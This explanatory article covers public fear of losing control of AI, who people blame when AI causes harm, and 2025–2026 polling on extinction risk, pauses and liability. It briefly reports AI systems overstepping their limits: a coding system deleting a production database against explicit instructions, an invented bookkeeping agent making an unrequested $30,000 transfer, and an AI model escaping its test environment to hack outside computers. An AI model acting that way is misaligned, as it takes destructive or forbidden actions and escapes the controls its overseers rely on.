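# Public fear of losing control of AI, and whom people blame for the harm: the company, the user or the AI itself

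## What it means to lose control of AI, to blame someone for it, and to think it inevitable

Public fear of losing control of AI is the worry among non-specialists that artificial intelligence will come to act in ways nobody can correct or stop. Pollsters measure it by asking samples of the population how concerned they are. Psychologists and legal scholars study whom people hold responsible when an AI system does harm, and whether people think anyone could still halt or redirect the technology. These attitudes affect which policies the public will accept, from safety rules for companies to a pause or a ban. A pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable AI, usually until developers meet some safety condition, while a ban prohibits developing a given kind of AI with no set end.

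"Control", "responsible" and "inevitable" each have several everyday meanings, and a survey answer is only as clear as the wording of the question. Among the parties people might blame, the developer is the company that builds an AI system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use or offers it to others, and is often also the developer. The user gives the system its task or acts on its output.

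### Three fears under one name

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, override or switch off an AI system that is doing harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it similarly, as a human operator no longer being able to prevent, constrain or reverse unintended outcomes. Beyond that core, specialists disagree. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared existing definitions and found that even the two with the broadest expert backing cover different events. One, in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This has arguably happened already, for instance when a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. That incident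 falls well short of the other definition, which also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

Stix and colleagues respond by grading the events. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in their example of human extinction. They put the line between the two lower grades at roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment, and warn that none of the boundaries is exact. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date"; taken literally, it covers a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails.

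People can also lose control of AI without the AI working against them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, where an AI system works around or against human oversight, from passive loss of control. In the passive case, people hand over important decisions because their competitors are doing so or because they trust the system, and the decisions eventually become too complex or opaque for anyone to check.

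Suppose pollsters ask, "How worried are you that AI could get out of control?" and three people answer "very". One pictures a system that resists being switched off. Another has read about criminals who clone a relative's voice to demand money. The third works in a warehouse where a scheduling program sets her shifts, and she has never found anyone who can change them.

Only the first of these people fears AI acting against human wishes. The voice-cloning software does exactly what the criminal wants, so the criminal controls it. The employer probably controls the scheduling program too, but the warehouse worker has lost control over part of her own life. Her complaint makes sense under the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which treats control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper argues that one always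 has to ask who has control and at what level, because a worker can lose some while humanity as a whole loses none.

These three people's worries call for different policies. A reliable off-switch would not stop voice-cloning fraud, and better policing of fraud would not help the warehouse worker, who would benefit more from a right of appeal. A single percentage for "worried about losing control" may include all three people.

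### One case, four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a bakery hires a freelance bookkeeper who uses an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks on its own. She rents the agent from an accounting-software company, which runs it on a model from a large AI developer. She tells the agent to tidy the bakery's accounts and goes to lunch. Without being told to move any money, the agent sends $30,000 from a separate account to the bank to pay down a loan. That money was for the bakery's taxes and the bank will not return it, so the bakery pays its taxes late and owes a penalty.

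The bookkeeper switches the agent off when she gets back, so this is not loss of control in any strong sense. Questions about responsibility come up long before an AI escapes anyone's control. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) sort these questions using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Separating the senses of "responsible" clears up most of the confusion in the question "Who is responsible?"

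Causal responsibility is a judgment that someone or something brought about an outcome, whether or not they did wrong. Porter and colleagues define a cause broadly, as any necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. This includes the bookkeeper's vague instruction, the payment permission that the software company left on by default, the training that produced the model's behaviour, and the transfer itself. It may also include the bakery's habit of keeping tax money in an unlabelled account.

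Blame is a judgment that someone or something did wrong in bringing about a harm. It requires a causal link, but a causal link is not enough. The bakery's owner helped to cause the loss, yet most people would probably not blame her for it. Whether the agent itself can be to blame is a separate dispute. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. They call this the standard view, and philosophers have defended it by arguing that machines lack consciousness, understanding or reasons of their own. Members of the public may disagree, but they cannot say so in a survey that leaves "the AI" off the list of answers.

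Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, and it can fall mostly on a party that bears little of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example from American law. A victim suffers an injury worth $100,000, and the jury puts 1% of the fault on the victim, 98% on one defendant and 1% on another. Under a rule called joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole remaining $99,000 from the defendant with 1% of the fault, and has reason to if that defendant is the one with money. Under such a rule, the software company could have to pay for almost all of the harm even if every juror blamed the bookkeeper more.

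The remaining sense of responsibility is a duty to prevent future harm, regardless of who was to blame for past harm. Porter and colleagues call this role-responsibility because it comes with a position. The software company sets the agent's permissions, so it ought to ensure that the agent cannot make payments without approval. A person can firmly believe that and still blame the bookkeeper for what happened. Asking people "Who should make sure AI is safe?" is therefore a poor way to find out whom they blame.

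### How people arrive at blame

The best-known psychological account is the Path Model of Blame. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets it out as a series of questions that people tend to take in order. The paper first explains that blame has a target and that the person who blames owes grounds for it. Blame differs from anger, since people can be angry at the weather, and from the judgment that an act was wrong. People accept "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but they don't accept that answer from someone who says that a particular person deserves blame.

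The process starts when someone notices an event that violates a norm, here the missing tax money. The observer then asks whether an agent, which in psychology means a person or group that acts, caused it. If a storm had destroyed the bakery's records, the owner might be upset but would have nobody to blame. If an agent did cause the event, the observer next asks whether the agent did so intentionally, and what follows depends on the answer.

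- On the intentional branch, the observer looks at reasons. A bookkeeper who moved the money to cover her own debts gets heavy blame. One who moved it to stop a theft in progress gets little or none.
- On the unintentional branch, the observer asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and then whether the agent had the capacity to do so. Capacity has two parts, being able to foresee the event and being physically able to stop it. Blame requires both obligation and capacity.

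All the humans in the bakery case fall on the unintentional branch. The bookkeeper had an obligation because looking after the accounts is her job, and perhaps she could have foreseen the transfer if the software's manual mentioned payments. The software company also had an obligation, and it had much more capacity to prevent the transfer because it controlled the permissions. The developer could shape how the model behaves in general but knew nothing about this bakery.

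AI agents do not fit the scheme well. Malle and colleagues restrict blame to agents that can understand and remember norms and change their behaviour accordingly. Whether people see an AI system as such an agent depends on mind perception, which is how far they credit a thing with agency (planning, self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure). Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that crediting a system with agency does not necessarily mean crediting it with experience. They also suspect that grammar plays a part: "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program in the position of a speaker. This is an example of anthropomorphic language, which gives an AI system human capacities or presents it as the one acting. "The agent decided to repay the loan" and "the software made a transfer that nobody had requested"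 describe the same event, so anyone writing a questionnaire about it has to choose a wording.

Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, disputes this orderly sequence and suggests that blame and causal judgment may influence each other as people imagine how things might have gone otherwise. If so, someone who already distrusts AI companies might see the company's causal role as larger. Malle and colleagues allow for shortcuts when an observer already knows the answer to a later step, and they don't claim that blame is free of emotion. But on their account, people blame more carefully partly because others can demand evidence. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* develops the same idea, arguing that communities set standards of evidence for blame because false or excessive blame does harm. An anonymous online survey mostly removes that pressure, which is a reason for some caution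 in assuming that people would defend their answers to their neighbours.

### When nobody seems to blame, and when the wrong person is

A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm and no person seems fairly to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn would produce more and more such gaps. His argument depends on control, because we hold people responsible only for what they could know about and choose. If an ordinary machine runs as the manual describes, the operator answers for the results, and if it has a defect, the manufacturer does. A learning machine, however, changes its own rules while in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The lift has no defect, because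 it learns by trial and error. Its manufacturer could not have predicted this particular failure, and the passenger only pressed a button.

In the Path Model, the gap arises because people lacked capacity. They had obligations, but nobody could foresee the event. The size of the gap depends on what they had to foresee. No one at the software company could have predicted that this agent would send this sum to this bank. It is much easier to predict that an agent with access to payments will sooner or later make a payment nobody wanted, and a cautious company would plan for that. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might still be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers, though he adds that a safe alternative may not have existed. The critic's best point, then, is that the gap shrinks a lot if people are blamed for deciding to release the machine rather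 than for its particular act.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the nearest human will be blamed for a machine's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her leading case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, the substitute reading was misleading, and managers had let a known fault run for weeks. Elish sees a risk that the safety driver in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 will be blamed in the same way.

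In Elish's cases, designers, managers and regulators are fair candidates for blame, but they are further from the scene than the person who gets blamed. The crumple zone may sometimes be how people fill a responsibility gap, but these cases have no such gap. The bookkeeper, who typed the instruction and went to lunch, is in the exposed position Elish describes.

### Inevitable, powerless, fatalistic

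Perceived inevitability is the belief that someone will build advanced AI no matter what anyone does. Powerlessness is the belief that one has no personal influence over AI. Fatalism combines perceived inevitability with the belief that trying to change the outcome is pointless.

A fatalist by definition believes in inevitability, but someone can believe in inevitability without being a fatalist, because people can prepare for what they can't prevent. Matthias, for example, dismisses giving up learning machines as "not a realistic option" but urges society to deal with the consequences. An engineer at an AI company may think that superhuman systems are certain to arrive and that her own work will make them safer, so she believes in inevitability without being fatalistic or feeling powerless. A voter may feel powerless without thinking anything is inevitable, because he believes that governments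 could stop AI tomorrow if they chose to but that no government will ever listen to him. Even a fatalist about the technology can feel some influence over it in his own life, by refusing to have it in the house or voting against it at work.

Fatalism may itself reduce people's control over AI. Chin and colleagues define control as including setting goals as well as reaching them, so they list "giving up" at the first failed goal among the ways to lose it. In that sense, a public that stopped trying to steer AI would have lost some control before any machine resisted. Fatalism also makes polls harder to interpret. Someone who wants a pause but thinks it impossible could honestly answer either yes or no when asked to support one, depending on whether she takes the question to mean "should it happen?" or "could it work?".

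### Four ways to ask who is to blame

Researchers ask about blame in opinion polls and in scenario experiments, where people judge short invented cases that differ in one chosen feature. The answer format matters in both. A respondent who has read about the bakery might blame the software company most, the developer nearly as much, the bookkeeper somewhat, and the AI agent not at all.

| Format | Her answer | What it forces on her |
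|---|---|---|
| Pick one party | The software company | She must name a single culprit, and the developer vanishes |
| Rank the parties | Company, developer, bookkeeper, agent | She must put them in order, but cannot show how close they are or that the agent is blameless |
| Rate each party from 0 to 10 | Company 8, developer 7, bookkeeper 5, agent 0 | She judges each alone and never has to trade one off against another |
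| Divide 100 points | Company 40, developer 35, bookkeeper 25, agent 0 | Every point for one party comes from the others, and the total must reach 100 |

If a thousand people shared her view exactly, a poll that let them pick only one answer would show 100% blaming the software company, even though none of them puts all the blame on it. Ratings avoid this problem, but they let a respondent give everybody a 9. That is a real opinion, but it is little help to a court that has to decide how much each party should pay.

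Asking respondents to divide 100 points of blame comes closest to what a court does. But respondents who see a responsibility gap, meaning they think nobody is to blame, can't express that view unless the list includes "no one". And if the survey leaves the AI system off the list, any points respondents would have given it have to go to a human or company. When respondents rate each party separately, leaving out the AI need not change the other ratings. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the first problem by asking a true-or-false question about each party's fault before asking for percentages, so respondents can first say that no party is at fault.

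## Opinion polls on the fear of losing control

Four American polls on AI came out between mid-September and early October 2026, and each found that a majority was worried. In the preceding weeks, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and accused it of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay asking the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea, but President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Many respondents had therefore probably heard the makers of AI describe their own product as a danger before they were polled.

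The polls cannot simply be averaged, because their questions were about quite different things.

### What the pollsters asked in September 2026

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, includes the poll question closest to loss of control. Most Americans told CBS they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though this was not the most common worry. The question does not quite measure fear of losing control, because people may still be able to stop an AI that acts this way. In the bakery case, the bookkeeper's agent acted on its own and did harm, but she switched it off after lunch.

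The same month, Politico's pollsters asked over 2,000 adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore reports that about two-thirds put the chance at "moderate" or higher. About 17% were "almost certain", and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The phrase "could potentially" covers even unlikely threats, so someone who puts the odds of extinction at one in a thousand could sensibly be very concerned, given the stakes.

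Neither Politico's question nor Quinnipiac's specified how the disaster would come about, so respondents could have been thinking of a government using AI fully under its control to design a plague. Quinnipiac also asked in a follow-up question which concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion. The 33% is a better measure of the fear of losing control than the 73%, but it is probably too low, because people who feared both had to choose one.

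The best documented of the four is the AP-NORC poll, run jointly by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, using a panel that it recruits by random sampling. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% think AI in the US is developing too quickly, 8% think it is developing too slowly, and about a quarter are content with the pace. About 8 in 10 also said it is "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

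That last figure is the only one of the four headline results that mentions human control, and it is weak evidence of fear, because people can call a goal very important without expecting it to fail. Most people would also say it is very important that the government keep drinking water clean, even if their own water is fine. But respondents were selective about what they called important. Only about half gave technological innovation the same weight, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. Human control is near the top of what Americans want from AI policy, however likely they think losing it is.

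The answer that AI is moving "too fast" is even vaguer. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job, and he pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. He also mentioned *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". Someone with those views could truthfully tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, that he is concerned about human survival and that the government should keep AI under control. His answers would raise three alarming percentages, even though his main concern was his job.

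### Much of the unease came before the warnings

To tell properly whether the events of September frightened people or whether they were already frightened, pollsters have to repeat questions in the same words.

The longest series of polls is from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Pew survey* (Knight, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by 22–28 June 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%. Pew published its own account in August, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). All of this rise therefore happened before the resignation and the Amodei essay.

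Quinnipiac's polls cover the whole period and ask whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September the figure was 53%, so the answers to this question show no sign that the warnings alarmed the public. Semafor reported that polling by Bentley University and Gallup also found opinion turning against AI, with nearly four in ten adults believing that it does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

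Views on the pace of AI development also appear stable, though figures from two different pollsters reveal little about change over time. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February, and AP-NORC puts it at 64% in September. The figures match partly by coincidence, because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for practically everybody. Among people with an opinion, 75% in Pew's survey thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 65% in AP-NORC's. That difference doesn't show that people became less concerned over the summer.

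Polls can appear to show either a surge or a collapse in public concern about AI, depending on which two are compared. *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll by Public First in which 44% of Americans said that AI was developing too quickly. A YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May found 71%. This gap is much more likely to come from differences in wording, answer options and sampling than from a quarter of the country changing its mind in a few weeks. Such differences can evidently produce gaps several times larger than the published margin of error.

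Fear that AI will cause human extinction has fluctuated. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very (19%) or somewhat (27%) concerned. When YouGov put the question to 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024, the total had fallen to 36%, MarketingProfs reports. A sample of that size has a margin of error of around three points, so the fall was probably real. YouGov saw concern rise again during 2025. General attitudes to AI have fluctuated too. Semafor describes the latest Bentley-Gallup result as a turn for the worse after two years of improvement.

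Pew's and Quinnipiac's repeated questions are both about AI in daily life, so they may not detect a rise in the fear of losing control. A person could become much more afraid of a system that nobody can switch off without changing her mind about chatbots and customer service. What happened in September may have increased that fear, but Americans were already uneasy about AI before its makers raised the alarm.

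### Jobs and misuse come first

The largest survey to set these fears side by side is the Anthropic Public Record. YouGov ran it online for Anthropic in November and December 2025, with 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* gives the results:

| Fear | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI will cost people their jobs | 64% |
| People will lose the ability to think for themselves | 56% |
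| Misinformation | 52% |
| A rogue AI destroys civilisation | 27% |

Rogue AI was the least common fear in the survey, and job loss was the most common in every state. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in which fears appear widespread. Even so, more than a quarter of respondents feared rogue AI, which most people would have associated with films a few years earlier. "Destroying civilisation" is also an extreme version of losing control, close to what Stix and colleagues call the strict kind. More people might well have chosen a milder description, such as an AI system that ignores instructions to stop.

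Other polls also found that loss of control ranks below other worries. When the Foundation for American Innovation made voters choose between AI disrupting the economy and AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards the economy. CBS News and Quinnipiac each found a worry more common than AI acting by itself, which in Quinnipiac's poll was people misusing AI. In 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

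AP-NORC's poll is the exception, since about as many respondents gave high importance to human control as to protecting workers. But they rated each policy goal separately, so they could rate both highly without choosing between them.

Job loss attracts public concern more easily than loss of control does. People know somebody who has been laid off and can picture it happening to them, whereas a loss of control on the scale of civilisation has never happened. Knight reports that by June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years before.

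The British seem to share this priority. Researchers at King's College London surveyed over 4,500 people in the UK, including students, young adults, employers and members of the public. Desmarais, in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, reports that seven in ten worried about the economic effects of AI-driven job losses. More than half expected widespread unemployment, and one in five thought it could lead to civil unrest. Bobby Duffy, one of the researchers, described a public watching AI develop "with more fear than excitement". He was describing a fear mainly about work, so his remark is not evidence that the British expect AI to escape human control.

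### Agreeing with a danger is easier than ranking it

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% told the magazine *The Argument* that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

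The poll results aren't enough to conclude that these voters don't care. Some may have agreed with a dramatic statement that they had never thought about before and would soon forget. Others may sincerely believe it but expect it to happen in fifty years, and have more immediate concerns, such as paying the rent. Still others may think that no politician can do anything about it, and so have no reason to vote on it. The poll can't distinguish between these groups, which would behave very differently if a party made AI safety central to a campaign.

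The share of "frightened" Americans falls quickly as the question demands more of them:

| What the respondent had to say | Share | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| I am concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| There is at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds | Politico, in Landymore, September 2026 |
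| I am concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 36% | YouGov, in MarketingProfs, late 2024 |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain, May–June 2026 |
| I am almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity | 17% | Politico, in Landymore, September 2026 |
| AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% | Jain, May–June 2026 |

The samples and dates differ, so the exact gaps between the rows mean little. Most of the drop still makes sense, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Homeowners who buy fire insurance, for example, are concerned about fire, but hardly any of them think their house is likely to burn down.

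The gap between 73% and 36% is harder to explain, because both questions asked how concerned people were about much the same catastrophe. Fear may have grown in the nearly two years between them. But earlier in 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology", without naming AI, would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that some technology will, so if people answered consistently, at most 41% were concerned about AI ending humanity at the time. They may not have answered consistently, since people often worry more about a named danger than about the general category it belongs to. Even so, Quinnipiac's softer wording, "could potentially threaten", probably explains a good part of the 73%. In the same YouGov survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

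Very few people mention the danger unprompted. When voters described their feelings about AI in their own words for Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 10% said they were afraid or called AI dangerous, and just 1% mentioned fears out of science fiction. Unlike leading questions, which exaggerate worries, open questions understate them, because people give whatever comes to mind first and leave out other worries they hold.

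Around two-thirds to three-quarters of Americans express concern when a pollster describes a catastrophe that could include losing control of AI. Roughly a quarter to a third pick AI acting by itself when they can also choose other dangers. Probably well under one in ten consider loss of control a leading political concern. Each figure is a fair answer to some question about public fear, but a campaigner who quotes the first as though it were the third is misleading people.

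### Party, age and familiarity with AI

Democrats and Republicans differ more on whether AI is developing too quickly than on how dangerous it is. In Politico's poll, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and the same share of each group was almost certain that it would. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control. But 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

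That 22-point gap may be new. A YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of only five points. Republicans may have been following the president, who had just spoken out against slowing down. This is only a guess, since the two polls came from different pollsters, but it is important to check. If it is right, Democrats and Republicans could become more firmly divided over the pace of AI even while both still want human control.

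The polls show no simple relationship between age and fear of AI. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60, and Bentley and Gallup found that nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI does more harm than good. But in a YouGov poll, adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to say the pace of AI development was about right, by 28% to 18%. In the British survey, almost half of the students thought AI was positive for the country, compared with 28% of the general public, though students are hardly typical of young people.

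In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI daily at work feared job losses, against 70% of those who never used it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks that hands-on experience shows people where AI falls short. An equally plausible explanation is that people who dislike AI avoid it. The pattern may not carry over to the fear of catastrophe. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, against 36% of all respondents. Claiming to know a lot about AI isn't the same as using it every day, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. But YouGov's result is a reason to doubt that more exposure to AI will reduce the fear of catastrophe.

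### Slower, but not stopped

The September polls agree more on policy than on fear. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The wording includes a drawback, which many questions about regulation leave out. Some 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, 74% of them "very" important, but "guardrails" could mean almost anything and are hard to oppose.

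Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. The most popular, at 47%, was to slow down. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, so 77% favored either a slowdown or a pause. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Politico's poll found much higher support for a halt. Landymore reports that 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough that development should pause, including 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. The alternative, preferred by 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters, was to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. People who simply want companies to be more careful had no obvious option, and might well have picked the pause as the closer of the two. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, more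 people chose it than chose stopping. Support for a pause among people who are also offered a moderate alternative is therefore probably nearer to 30% than to 48%.

Americans also seem to believe AI leaders' warnings without trusting the leaders themselves. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Yet only 26% in Politico's poll thought those leaders were talking about extinction as a marketing stunt. These views are compatible, because a warning that could hurt the speaker's business is easier to believe than a promise that helps it. Only 15% of respondents in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about how to build and deploy the technology. Trust in politicians is also low. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

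## Opinion polls on who is to blame

People who distrust AI companies may still blame somebody else when an AI system does harm. In the summer of 2026, pollsters could ask about a real case, after reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during internal testing. One of these systems, an OpenAI model, escaped its closed test environment and hacked outsiders. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found that a message on AI risk that included this episode worked with both liberals and conservatives.

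### Britons mostly blame the company

In August, YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility for incidents like these. A majority (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI system. Far fewer chose the individual researchers or engineers involved (14%), government or regulators (8%) or the company that suffered the breach (7%), and 14% didn't know. Among people who named anyone, about two-thirds named the AI company.

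YouGov treats these answers as views on accountability, responsibility and blame alike. A respondent might think that a careless engineer did wrong but that his employer should pay for the damage. She would name the engineer if she took the question to be about blame, and the company if she took it to be about liability. The 56% probably includes some people who were thinking of blame and some who were thinking of liability.

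The engineers running a test are the people closest to the machine, so Elish would expect them to be blamed. Only one Briton in seven held them mainly responsible, which is fairly weak evidence against her worry. Newspapers covering her cases had a particular operator or driver to write about, whereas YouGov's respondents probably had no engineer in mind, and it is easier to blame a large company than a person one can't picture. The engineers presumably worked for the company anyway. If so, 70% of Britons placed the main responsibility within the firm, but differed over whether it belonged to the organisation or to members of its staff.

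Among over-65s, 21% blamed individual researchers or engineers most, compared with 10–14% in the other age groups. The share who blamed the company most was similar in every age group, at 55–58%.

The 7% who blamed the breached company most may have thought its computers were too easy to break into. The bakery's owner would face a similar complaint because she kept her tax money in an unlabelled account.

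### Two different companies

An earlier YouGov survey produced almost the same headline figure about a different kind of company. YouGov asked over 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's AI chatbot gives out wrong information. At the time, an airline was in the news because its chatbot had promised a discount that turned out not to be available to a passenger booking a flight for a family emergency.

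| Party | British poll on AI under test | 17-market survey on chatbot errors |
|---|---|---|
| Company that both built and deployed the system | 56% | No separate figure |
| Company using the system | No separate figure | 54% |
| Developer of the system | No separate figure | 26% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% | No separate figure |
| Government or regulators | 8% | No separate figure |
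| Company that suffered the breach | 7% | No separate figure |
| Customers | No separate figure | 3% |
| No one | No separate figure | 3% |

Most people in both surveys blamed the company, but the company's role differed. In the chatbot survey, it was the deployer, an airline that may well have bought its chatbot from another firm. In the British poll, it was an AI developer testing its own system, so it was both developer and deployer. The answer YouGov offered ("built and deployed") combines the two roles. It would be chosen both by people who think makers must always answer for their products and by people who think responsibility passes to whoever puts the product to use.

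Only the chatbot survey separates these two opinions, and in it respondents blamed the deployer over the developer by about two to one. A plausible reason, based on the Path Model, is that an airline has an obligation to its passengers and the capacity to check what its chatbot tells them about fares. The survey's wording may also have widened the gap, because "the developer of the company's chatbot" makes the developer sound like a minor contractor.

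Both surveys are consistent with people blaming whichever organisation was running the system when it went wrong. If people do assign blame this way, most would blame the accounting-software company in the bakery case before the developer of the underlying model. But an airline could have caught a wrong fare by testing its own chatbot. A deployer has much less chance of foreseeing that a model will break into a stranger's computer, so the developer's share of the blame would probably be higher in a case like that, though neither survey included one.

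The 3% figure for customers is weak evidence of how harshly people judge users, because the customer in the chatbot survey was the victim. She asked a question, believed the answer and lost money. The bookkeeper who gave an agent a vague task and went to lunch was also a user, but the result harmed someone else.

YouGov also asked whether companies should generally be responsible when their chatbots give out wrong information, and 71% of consumers said yes. By comparison, 54% said the company using the chatbot was most to blame, so at least 17% of respondents held companies responsible in general without blaming that company most. A poll that asked only who was most to blame would not have shown this.

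The 71% is also not much lower than the figures for errors that don't involve AI. Some 76% held companies responsible for what customer service staff say, and 79% for what appears on company websites. Few people seem to excuse a company because the error came from a chatbot.

In Great Britain, 81% of respondents held companies responsible for chatbot errors, compared with 57% in France. The British were also the most likely to hold companies responsible for errors on their websites (88%), and the French were the least likely (67%). Most of the gap between the two countries therefore probably reflects how people see companies rather than how they see AI.

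### Blame the company, call the government

In the British poll, only 8% thought that government or regulators were the most responsible for the incidents, yet 61% supported stricter government regulation of how companies test AI. So at least 53% wanted stricter regulation even though they mainly blamed somebody else or had no culprit in mind. These views are consistent, because a government can impose rules on every AI company, whoever was to blame for the last incident.

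YouGov found slightly more support, 64%, for making companies legally liable for damage that their AI systems cause. It found 42% support for independent audits before deployment and 24% for self-regulation and voluntary codes of conduct. These figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently support several remedies. Some of the 24% may want voluntary codes on top of the law, so the share who would leave the industry to regulate itself could be much smaller.

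People who support liability may also disagree about when a company should pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable for harm their agents cause, or liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for a break-in even if it had tested its model as carefully as possible. Many of the 64% may not have considered that case. Those who would still hold the developer liable close Matthias's responsibility gap in a different way, by making somebody pay even when nobody was to blame.

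American opinion on liability looks similar, although the best available question is loaded. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. In the survey, 59% said that people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold "AI developers and/or deployers" liable for damages. Another 20% preferred that Congress protect AI companies from liability, and 21% were unsure. As an example of harm that companies would not have to pay for, the protection option described an AI service helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon. Given that example, it is surprising that 20% still chose protection. Because the question said "and/or", the 59% figure doesn't show whether Americans would hold the developer or the deployer liable.

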